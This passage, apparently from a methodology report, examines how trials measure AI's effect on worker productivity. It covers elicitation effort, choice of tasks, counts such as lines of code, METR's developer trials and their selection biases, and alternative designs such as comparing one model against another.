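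More computation might have made the code more reliable. Becker and colleagues suggest having agents make many attempts in parallel and using another model to pick the best. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

The real gain would be smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same point. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, when a model failed a series of coding requests in two scaffolds, it first went wrong at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. The model that picks the best attempt would also make mistakes. If the developer chose instead, reviewing three attempts could take longer than writing the code.

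Becker and colleagues point out that earlier trials found speedups with similarly little computation, so the small amount of computation doesn't explain why their result differed. More computation might still have turned the slowdown into a speedup. They think better scaffolds, or training a model on the repository, might also have done so.

Researchers who want to test a model's limits spend far more. For its index of freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety allows up to 24 hours and $50 to $150 per project, and has a second agent criticise the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The Center found that this loop improved results. In the round that introduced the new set-up, the best score rose from 4.2% to 15.8% of projects. That round also used new models, so the share of the gain due to elicitation is unknown.

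### What counts as fair elicitation

To estimate AI's present effect on the economy, researchers should test ordinary use, including clumsy prompts, spending caps and features nobody has switched on, because these are part of how people work. They should test expert use instead if they want to know what a model makes possible. Expert use is also closer to conditions at AI companies, where skilled users have large budgets.

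Nadgir and colleagues also ran a trial that comes close to expert use. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers with and without GPT-5.4. They ran the model at its highest reasoning setting in Codex CLI, with a prepared prompt and a computing environment built for the job. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, so the actual speedup may be larger. But most researchers would have to build the environment and write the prompt themselves, so their gain could be much smaller.

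*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In the trial, 153 novices did laboratory work, and about half of them could choose freely among leading models. Everyone had four hours of training in using the models, but those with access did not complete the work significantly more often than those without, and they had trouble getting accurate answers for their tasks. The trial measured what these novices could get from the models, which may be much less than an expert could get.

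One objection to expert prompting is that it credits the model with a person's knowledge. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), which tested models on statistical programming, argues that writing a better prompt would require expertise in statistics and coding, so the better output would reflect the prompter's skill. This argument is strong when the prompt hints at the solution, because writing it took that knowledge, but weaker for general instructions that anyone can reuse. Nadgir and colleagues, for example, used the same template for all 20 papers, and a company could build a similar one into its product.

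A trial can subtract the time an expert spends helping from the time the agent saves. Suppose an expert spends 40 hours preparing an agent that then saves 1.5 hours per task. Over 20 tasks the agent saves 30 hours, so the firm loses 10 hours overall. Over 1,000 tasks it saves 1,500 hours, so the 40 hours hardly matter. A small trial that leaves out the preparation time therefore overstates the gain for a team with only a few such tasks, but is about right for a large company with many.

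## How the choice of tasks moves the result

A trial's result also depends on which tasks the participants do. Researchers can set an artificial task or use people's real work, limit how long each task may take, and choose code that is new or familiar to the participants. They can also define the outcome before anyone uses AI, or count whatever people produce afterwards. Each choice can change the measured effect, even if the model and its users stay the same.

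### A toy web server

The best-known early figure for AI coding tools comes from a task that suited them unusually well. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in May and June 2022 in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as people typed, took 71 minutes on average, while those without it took 161. That is a 55.8% cut in time (95% interval 21% to 89%), or an uplift of 2.26. The averages leave out people who didn't finish, about a quarter of the participants.

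Participants had to write what the instructions called a "toy HTTP server engine." It had to read a request as text and return the right text in reply, but did not have to handle network traffic. They started from skeleton code and could see the twelve tests that their program had to pass. Timing stopped when it passed them all, and faster participants earned more, from $20 to $160.

Becker and colleagues note that simple web servers probably appear often in the data used to train models, which gives AI an advantage it lacks on most work. Participants also didn't have to understand an existing project, satisfy a reviewer or maintain the code later. The trial did not measure code quality beyond the tests. Peng and colleagues chose a standard task because it allowed precise measurement, and they warned that the benefit might differ on other tasks.

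Later studies generally found smaller effects than the 55.8% time saving in the Copilot web-server trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, notes that a McKinsey lab study reported similar savings, but that every extension to a broader population found a smaller effect. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial at Google, developers with AI were about 21% faster. According to the review, the 26% increase in pull requests found by Cui and colleagues is roughly half the original effect, but the 55.8% measures time saved and the 26% measures added output. Taking 55.8% less time means getting 126% more done per hour, so the web-server effect is almost five times as large as the 26%.

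Part of that gap may exist because one trial timed a single coding task and the other counted developers' output across their whole jobs. If coding takes up 40% of a developer's week, making it 2.26 times as fast raises weekly output by 29%, which is close to the 26% increase in the second trial. The 40% is an assumption and the trials had different participants, so the match could be a coincidence.

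The web-server trial is now mainly of historical interest. A current coding agent could write such a program with almost no help, so repeating the trial would probably show a much larger speedup. That speedup would still reveal little about work on large projects.

### Short tasks in familiar code

In its 2025 trial, METR used developers' real tasks but asked the developers to split any that would take more than two hours. One participant said the tasks were the usual ones, "but sampled from the small end". The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

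The limit on task length could have made AI look worse than it was. Suppose explaining a job to an agent takes 20 minutes regardless of the job's length, and the agent then cuts the time the work itself takes by 30%. A one-hour task takes 20 + 42 = 62 minutes with AI, slightly longer than by hand. An eight-hour job takes 20 + 336 = 356 minutes, 26% less than by hand. If a trial divides that job into eight one-hour tasks and the developer has to explain each one separately, the job takes 8 × 62 = 496 minutes, 3% longer than by hand.

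Becker and colleagues consider the net effect of the two-hour task limit unclear. Short, well-defined tasks are easier for AI, but they are also easier for an expert working alone. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so early-2025 models might have done badly on the jobs that developers split up. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so the same limit would probably hide more of AI's benefit today.

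Measuring one task at a time can also miss the gain from running several agents at once, which people can now do. METR (2026) studied how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January. The person with the largest estimated time saving ran at least 2.3 agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This is weak evidence because it rests on one person, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

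The age of the code is another reason the 2025 trial may have given a low figure. At the company that told its staff to double output, AI helped much more in newer repositories than in older ones. However, He et al. note that the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

METR's second trial gives less support to the idea that AI helps more with newer code. It included 47 new developers from more varied projects, some of them smaller and less mature. METR estimated that AI reduced their completion time by only 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Some developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true saving may be larger.

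The effect varies with the task even within one trial. In TFD's reanalysis of the second trial, AI saved more time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, so a trial with more such tasks would show a larger average saving. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the true difference may be smaller.

### Counts that AI can inflate

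Researchers can define in advance what counts as finishing an artificial task. When they study real work, they often count lines of code, commits or pull requests instead, and AI can raise these counts without more work getting done. METR's 2025 trial avoided this problem by timing tasks that developers had defined in advance.

In the same trial, counting lines of code would have made a slowdown look like a speedup. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour and took 19% longer, so they wrote about 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19). Measured in lines, the uplift would have been 1.24, but measured in tasks it was 0.84. The 47% increase was not statistically significant. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, compared completed pull requests from the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds. The pull requests for which AI was allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57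 times as many lines as the others.

The result also depends on which output is counted. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open-source projects in languages that GitHub Copilot supported. After Copilot's introduction, lines of code rose 17.7%, but commits rose only 4.1% and pull requests 4.3%. Developers also had to rework more of the code they submitted.

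Agents have made the problem worse. In the interview study *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one organisation's AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee could not say what the extra code was worth.

Researchers can check whether a higher count reflects real work. At the company with the target, pull requests got larger, and He and colleagues found that the number for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number. Such checks can provide evidence against gaming, but they cannot measure the value of the extra features.

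Converting a count into value requires a model of how the work fits together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa estimates what the increase means for a researcher's total output with the formula

uplift = M^β

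Here M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. If researchers spent half their time coding, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, M falls to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. The 1.83 figure is a rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial, and newer models may use a different number of lines. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Researchers may also be using AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, which would make the uplift smaller.

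### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In its May note, METR gives a more general account of how AI changes the work people choose. It calls the work that someone would do in a typical day without AI their old tasks, and the work they choose once AI is available their new tasks. New tasks can include work that doesn't use AI. The note then defines three kinds of uplift:

- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
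- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

Under certain assumptions, these always have the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this for a person who has a fixed number of hours and chooses the most valuable mix of tasks. The person must know how long each task takes with and without AI. Doing twice as much of every task must also produce twice the value (homogeneity of degree one).

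If AI lets someone finish their old tasks in half the time, they could do twice as much of each and produce twice the value. Any different mix they choose instead must be worth at least as much, so value at least doubles.

The same reasoning gives the upper limit. Suppose the new tasks would take three times as long without AI. Before AI, the person could have spent the day doing a third as much of each new task, for a third of the value. They preferred the old tasks, so those must have been worth at least a third as much as the new ones, which means the value of the day's work has at most tripled.

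Economists use similar reasoning to measure the cost of living when prices and shoppers' purchases both change. METR uses the hours each task takes in place of prices.

In METR's example, an engineer completes four documents and four pull requests a day, at an hour each. If AI halves the time for a pull request, these old tasks take 4 + 2 = 6 hours, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. With AI, the engineer can instead complete four documents and eight pull requests in the same eight hours. Those new tasks would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on them is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

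The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for having no extra documents. For illustration, METR assumes that value = √(documents × pull requests). The old day's value is √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day's is √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

The three figures are much further apart if AI has a larger effect. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

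| Time per pull request | Old day's work | New day's work | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, cut to half an hour | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 hours, cut to 1 hour | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | +67% | +124% | +200% |

In the second row, the old tasks take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight without it. The new tasks take eight hours with AI but would take 24 without it. The same model therefore gives an uplift of either 1.67 or 3, depending on whether researchers test the old tasks or the new ones.

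The difference is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them much faster. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour. The chart would have taken 40 hours by hand, but the analyst would have been willing to spend only two hours on it. The uplift is 40, although the chart is worth only about two hours of the analyst's ordinary work. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount. One of them had hardly written any personal apps before but now builds them with Claude Code, and they take his earlier lack of interest as evidence that the apps weren't worth much.

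### How a task list goes out of date

A trial that keeps using old tasks can miss most of the gain from better models. Suppose a later model in METR's second example makes pull requests 20 times as fast. The uplift in value doubles from 2.24 to 4.47, while the uplift on old tasks rises only from 1.67 to 1.9. The uplift on old tasks can never exceed 2, because writing the documents still takes half of the old day. A forecaster who looked only at old-task trials could conclude that progress had almost stopped. The gain in value is smaller if the extra pull requests are less useful than METR's formula assumes.

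Researchers who use today's tasks risk overstating the gain from AI, because some of those tasks would not have been done without it. In its study of seven staff members, METR had an AI model estimate how long their Claude Code tasks would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings factors ranged from 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. For one person, METR checked eight pull requests and found that 3.5 of them would not have been done without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

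Epoch AI used a similar method on pull requests from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, contributors produced work that would have taken them more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch also calls its estimates an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

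Combining old and new tasks in one calculation can also cause errors. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. An 80% cut makes work five times as fast, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.17. But the 11% describes how people spent their time before AI, while the 80% comes from requests that people chose to give Claude. If people choose the requests where Claude helps most, it saves less time on the rest of that 11%, and the estimate is too high.

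The tasks in METR's trials probably fall between those developers chose before AI and those they would choose with it, because developers picked them knowing that AI existed but that they might have to work without it. In the second trial, some developers said they attempted different kinds of task now that they had agents. A larger speedup in a later trial can therefore come from a change in tasks as well as from better models, and the trial's average does not separate the two.

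Researchers can use surveys to ask about value directly. Respondents to METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, as METR had expected, though METR suspects that the highest estimates of value are exaggerated.

### Why the inequality may fail

The inequality assumes that people know where AI helps, and METR's 2025 trial is a clear example of people getting this wrong. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a document but makes each pull request take a quarter longer, and an engineer believes it mainly speeds up pull requests. With AI, the four documents and four pull requests that used to fill an eight-hour day would take 2 + 5 = 7 hours, an uplift of 1.14 on the old tasks. Instead, the engineer spends one hour writing two documents and seven hours writing 5.6 pull requests. That work would have taken 7.6 hours without AI, so the uplift on the new tasks is 0.95. By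 METR's formula, the uplift in value is 0.84, lower than both.

People may also choose tasks for reasons other than immediate output. An engineer might spend a week experimenting with agents to work faster next month, which lowers the value of that week's work. Kwa suspects that some researchers write more code because they enjoy working with AI. METR adds that employers find it very difficult to incentivise people to maximise productivity.

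There is also no single correct way to divide work into tasks. A researcher could treat "write a report" as one task, or count the reading, analysis, drafting and charts separately. If AI leads someone to add ten charts to a report, the researcher must decide whether to count this as the same task done differently or as ten new tasks. The measured uplift can depend on that decision.

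## Workers who will not give up AI for a trial

A trial that compares work with and without AI needs people who will do some of their work without it. As developers came to rely on coding agents, fewer agreed to this, and many who did agree kept some tasks out of the trial. Both can cause selection effects, errors that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. METR ran into this problem when it repeated its slowdown trial in late 2025.

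### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, and the median developer had ten years of experience. METR again randomized which tasks allowed AI, but it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

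| Developers | Change in completion time | Interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The minus signs mean that both groups were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero.

People soon repeated the result without its qualifications. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns of posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, when METR had said its data were too compromised to rely on. *Vibe Coding*, the review of coding studies, mentions the selection effects but still grades the trial "High (RCT, hedged)".

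The +19% figure covers all 16 developers in the first trial, while the −18% figure covers only the ten who came back, so the change between them is also not a clean before-and-after comparison.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

Some developers never joined, and a growing share told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. These developers probably expect the most from AI. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment for the first trial, although Becker and colleagues mention one developer who said afterwards that they were unlikely to take part again because of it.

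METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI than before, and partly because the pay was lower. It is hard to tell how much each mattered. Working without AI takes developers longer, and METR pays for the extra hours. A developer who values their time at $100 an hour gains from those hours at the first trial's rate of $150, but loses at the second trial's rate of $50. They might refuse the second trial even if AI had not improved, so a rise in refusals is a poor measure of progress in AI.

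Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

At least one developer had already withheld tasks in the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended work on new code because it was harder to describe as a task, though AI might have helped more with it. The first trial's 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic as well, but one person's account isn't enough to estimate by how much.

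Some developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This can distort the comparison even if AI speeds up every task by the same proportion. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take one hour by hand and half take four, and AI cuts the time for each by a fifth. The tasks average 2.5 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer abandons half of the four-hour tasks in the no-AI condition, the remaining no-AI tasks also average 2 hours, so the comparison shows no time saved.

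Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, corrects this error if the developers knew in advance which tasks would be long, but not if they abandoned tasks that turned out harder than expected. In the first trial, the problem was about equally common in both conditions. Becker and colleagues report that developers did not get to seven no-AI tasks and six AI-allowed ones, and deliberately dropped another 24, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as difficulty.

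Unfinished tasks threaten the trial's internal validity because developers abandon them after random assignment, so the two groups of tasks may no longer be comparable. When people refuse to join or withhold tasks beforehand, the comparison is still fair for the remaining work, but the result may not apply to the work left out. METR nevertheless considers unfinished tasks the smaller problem, presumably because fewer developers left tasks unfinished than withheld them.

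### Timing people who run several agents

Agents also made finished tasks harder to time. Some developers told METR that they often did unrelated work while an agent ran and had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

For example, suppose a developer spends 10 minutes briefing an agent, works on a different task for the 40 minutes it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the agent's task would have taken an hour by hand, the developer would report no saving if they logged the whole hour, but a 67% saving if they logged only the 20 minutes they spent on it themselves. The second figure is closer to the truth if the other task went as well as usual. But if interruptions from the agent slowed the other task, and that task was in the no-AI condition, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

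METR's February study of staff transcripts avoided double-counting time when someone had several Claude Code sessions open. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person typed a message in any session. This gives a rough total for the day, although it leaves out windows in which someone only read or tested code. It does not divide the time between tasks, which a trial needs to do if it assigns AI task by task.

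Some developers also told METR that they wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, or that the quality of the code differed. In those cases, the trial compared times for work that was not equivalent.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because the missing people and tasks are probably those with the most to gain. An example shows how large the error could be. Developers have work that would take 100 hours by hand. They submit 80 hours of it, on which AI saves 5%, and withhold 20 hours, on which AI would save 70%. The trial finds a saving of 5%, but the true figure is:

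0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%

These numbers are invented, and it is a coincidence that the answer matches METR's estimate for returning developers.

The size of the error depends heavily on how much work is missing, which METR does not report. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their work, 10% of the hours would be missing, and the true saving in the example would be 11.5%.

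Leaving out a few long tasks can still change the measured saving a lot. Suppose the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5%, and withholds one task that AI would cut from 20 hours to two. The trial then covers ten of the eleven tasks but only half the hours. Across all eleven, AI cuts 40 hours of work to 21, a saving of 47.5%. However, the 20-hour figure is the developer's own guess. The developer might also never have done that task without AI, in which case the time saved overstates the benefit.

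METR points out that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the trial probably lacks the most active AI users, who matter most to forecasters of AI progress.

The estimates are a "lower bound" only with respect to selection bias. Chance could still have made them too high, and the intervals allow for a slowdown of up to 9%. METR bases its belief in a larger speedup by early 2026 on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for a wider audience, makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration", though it also calls the trial method "now unreliable". The intervals fit the more cautious wording better.

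### What a reanalysis can and cannot correct

If AI saved the same proportion of time for every person and task, it would not matter which ones were missing from a trial. TFD therefore used METR's data to check how much the effect varied. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, and 5% on the rest. In a separate model, the average saving was 7%, and the developer who gained most saved 25%.

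Estimates for individual developers are very uncertain. The first trial's researchers told the participant who had withheld daunting tasks that this person's result lay between a 200% slowdown and a 40% speedup. TFD did not try to calculate the uncertainty in the new estimates.

TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial would have found with nothing missing, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent:

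1. For the missing tasks, TFD added the 7-point difference between the two kinds of task to the overall saving of 6%, and averaged the result with the original 6%. This gives about 9.5%.
2. For the missing developers, TFD did the same with the 25% saving of the developer who gained most, which gives about 28.5%.
3. The average of these two figures is about 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

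TFD deliberately chose values that lead to a large speedup and warns that the method can't truly correct for selection. It assumes that every missing developer gained as much as the most successful one in the trial. It also assumes that half the tasks are missing, which METR's survey does not show. The guess could still be too low, because developers kept out the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. The data contain no outcomes for those tasks, so no reanalysis can establish how much time AI would have saved on them.

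The reanalysis is more useful as evidence of the error's direction. AI seems to have helped more where developers expected it to, so it would probably have saved more time on the tasks they withheld than on the ones they submitted.

### Whether refusal is evidence of a benefit

Developers' refusal to work without AI may not show that it makes them much more productive. The Next Web argues that "the dependency has outpaced the evidence" and that developers may insist on AI even if it creates more bugs than it prevents.

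The first trial supports this objection. Becker and colleagues found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI had slowed them down on average. Some said working with AI took less effort, and one "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using it. People can reasonably prefer an easier way of working that takes longer, but they can also be wrong about which way is faster, as these developers were.

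In METR's spring 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, but METR calls this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. What a worker would pay also differs from the tool's value, since much of the benefit goes to the employer. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

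Refusal is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps, but it can still bias a trial. The direction of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate the benefit on all of them. In the first trial, developers were far too optimistic overall but had some idea of where AI would help, and TFD found a similar pattern in the second.

That makes METR's lower bound plausible but doesn't prove it, because developers might be especially wrong about the tasks they withhold. If the 20 hours of withheld work in the earlier example took 10% longer with AI, instead of 70% less time, the true saving would be 0.8 × 5% − 0.2 × 10% = 2%, and the trial's estimate of 5% would be too high.

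People who dislike the no-AI condition but stay in the trial can also make AI look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of "resentful demoralization", in which people without AI become discouraged and try less hard. If a task normally takes 100 minutes without AI and 90 with it, AI saves 10% of the time. If discouraged workers take 110 minutes without AI, the measured saving rises to 18%.

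### Novices and volunteers

Researchers decide whom to recruit before anyone can refuse the no-AI condition. Earlier studies mostly found that AI helps less experienced workers more, which is partly why Becker and colleagues chose experts. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the 26% average gain in Cui and colleagues' Copilot trials came mainly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable speedup.

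A trial with many novices can therefore overstate the gain for experts. If juniors gained 40% and seniors 5%, a trial with 60% juniors would find an average gain of 26%, while a team with 10% juniors would gain 8.5%, about a third as much. Only the 26% comes from a real trial, and the other figures are hypothetical.

Volunteers can differ from their colleagues in ways that are harder to see. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland that was open to all staff. Volunteers said whether they would rather work on documents or data. The researchers considered assigning the two tasks at random but feared losing participants, so they mostly gave people the task they preferred. As a result, technical and data professionals made up a larger share of the data group than of the bank's staff. This may be why participants without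 AI did relatively well on the data task, which may have left AI less room to improve the results.

### Firms that agree to take part

Employers also choose whether to take part in a trial, and the choice can bias the result in either direction. The difference between a trial's average and the average for everyone it is meant to represent is:

bias = covariance between taking part and the size of the effect ÷ share taking part

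If people who gain more are more likely to take part, the covariance is positive and the trial overstates the benefit. If they are more likely to stay away, as METR suspects the most enthusiastic AI users are, the covariance is negative and the trial understates the benefit. In the example with 20 withheld hours, dividing the covariance of −10.4 percentage points by the share of 0.8 gives −13 points, which is the gap between the trial's 5% and the true 18%.

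Researchers can rarely measure this bias among organisations, because they would need the same trial at many sites. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) could measure it using trials run by Opower, a company that mailed households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and offering tips for saving energy. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials of these letters with 58 electric utilities and 8.6 million households.

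Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences between households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The media had reported that the programme saved around 2% of energy use, so the error was about a fifth to a third of the reported effect. An experiment before those ten trials, with about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than theirs.

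The early sites did better for several reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, which could save more. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and then saw smaller effects. These decisions were sensible, but they made the early results a poor predictor of the later ones.

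Adjusting for known differences between sites works only if, after the adjustment, a site's participation is unrelated to the size of the effect. Allcott found signs that this condition did not hold and concluded that even 111 trials might not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country. Adding more sites does not remove the bias if they all join for similar reasons.

Trials with unrepresentative participants can have serious consequences. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it relatively effective, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better with drugs.

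Firms that host AI trials may differ from others in similar ways. A firm with good documentation and automated tests is probably more willing to try coding agents, and its agents are likely to produce more usable code, so a trial there would overstate the gain elsewhere. Allcott notes that selection can also have the opposite effect, because innovative organisations may already have many effective programmes and gain little from one more. Similarly, a firm that already uses good coding assistants may gain less from a new agent than a firm that has none.

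Recruiting methods can make the sample even less representative. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) notes that researchers often approach the sites likely to supply the most participants, and that many sites decline. In an evaluation of American job training cited by Allcott, 16 of the 200 sites that researchers approached agreed to take part.

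## Study designs that cope with changing models

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced that METR would redesign its trial because so many developers refused to work without AI. Researchers can instead compare AI models with each other, make the no-AI condition easier to accept, reuse old measurements of people working without AI, or study a company from the inside without randomising anything. Each option removes some errors and introduces others.

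### One model against another

A trial can give every participant AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. All participants had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

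Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight. METR therefore estimates that the Fable 5 users worked 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

A trial that compares an older model with a newer one gives keen AI users no reason to stay away, and participants can't withhold tasks because the researchers set them. It may also reduce the effect of expectations, since everyone has an AI model. But experienced users may recognise the older model and try less hard with it.

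The 1.8 figure measures progress between two models, not uplift over working without AI. The time the task would take without AI cancels out:

uplift with Fable 5 ÷ uplift with Opus 4.6 = time with Opus 4.6 ÷ time with Fable 5

If someone without AI needed 24 hours to get the same result, Opus 4.6 would give an uplift of 3 and Fable 5 an uplift of about 5.5. If they needed only six hours, Opus 4.6 would slow them down (an uplift of 0.75) and Fable 5 would speed them up (1.36). The pilot's result is equally compatible with both of these unaided times.

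Researchers could estimate the uplift over no AI by linking the comparison to an older trial that had a no-AI condition. If that trial tested Opus 4.6 on similar work, they could multiply its uplift by 1.8. Longer chains are less reliable. If the links have independent errors of equal size, a chain of four has twice the error of a single link on the log scale.

The ratio also depends on which result researchers use as the target. People often find the largest savings in a slow script early on. Suppose Opus 4.6 users cut a 60-minute run to 21 minutes in their first 4.4 hours, and to 20 minutes by the end. Fable 5 users who reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours would have reached the target 1.8 times as fast, though their script would run only one minute faster than the others' at that point.

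The pilot had only one task, which a computer can score, and models have improved fastest on that kind of work. More participants would make the ratio more precise for this script but would not show whether it holds for planning experiments or writing reports. Counting active human time leaves out the cost of running the models. METR published the pilot as a note, which gets less review than its main research posts.

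Results from a trial that compares models can still go out of date. Epoch AI had already reported on Fable 5.2 when the pilot appeared on 30 November. Researchers can run such a trial only while the older model is still available.

### Short trials and assignment by person

To directly measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, researchers still need people to work without it. Some people who would refuse to give up AI for months might do so for a few days if the pay is good. Lower pay probably contributed to the refusals in METR's second trial. A short trial also leaves less time for a company to change the model midway.

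Participants in a short trial may still be learning the tool, and the researchers won't see how much work it takes to repair poor AI output later. Long projects don't fit into a few days either. Hourly pay gives participants little reason to finish quickly. A flat fee for the week would avoid that problem but might encourage careless work.

Even a very short trial can be out of date by the time it is published. In *Lessons from an AI-Sprint*, Wendering, Ratkovic and colleagues (2025) describe a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved scholarly manuscripts with or without AI tools. They acknowledge that newer models had already overtaken the ones they tested. In the earlier example of a trial whose model is 13 months old at publication, cutting data collection from four months to three days would still leave the model about nine months old.

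Researchers can also assign AI by person instead of by task, so each participant works either with AI or without it throughout. Developers then can't abandon their no-AI tasks while finishing the others, and an agent working on one task can't interrupt a no-AI task. Researchers also have less need to work out how much time a person spent on each task, since they can compare total output.

The drawback is a loss of precision, because some people are much faster than others. If half of N people get AI and each does m tasks, the standard error of the effect on log time is:

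standard error = √(4 ÷ N × (b² + w² ÷ m))

When each person does tasks both with and without AI, differences between people's average speeds don't add to the error in the estimated effect, as long as AI affects everyone equally. With 16 people doing 15 tasks each, and a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time between one person's tasks, the standard error is about 0.08, as in METR's 2025 trial. If each person is instead assigned to work either with or without AI, and people's average log times have an assumed standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error rises to 0.21. If AI had no effect, a typical 95% interval would then run from 34% less time to 52% more. Researchers would need about 120 developers to get the standard error back to 0.08.

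Assigning AI access by person may also increase refusals, since a participant could lose AI for the whole trial. If people drop out after they learn their assignment, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

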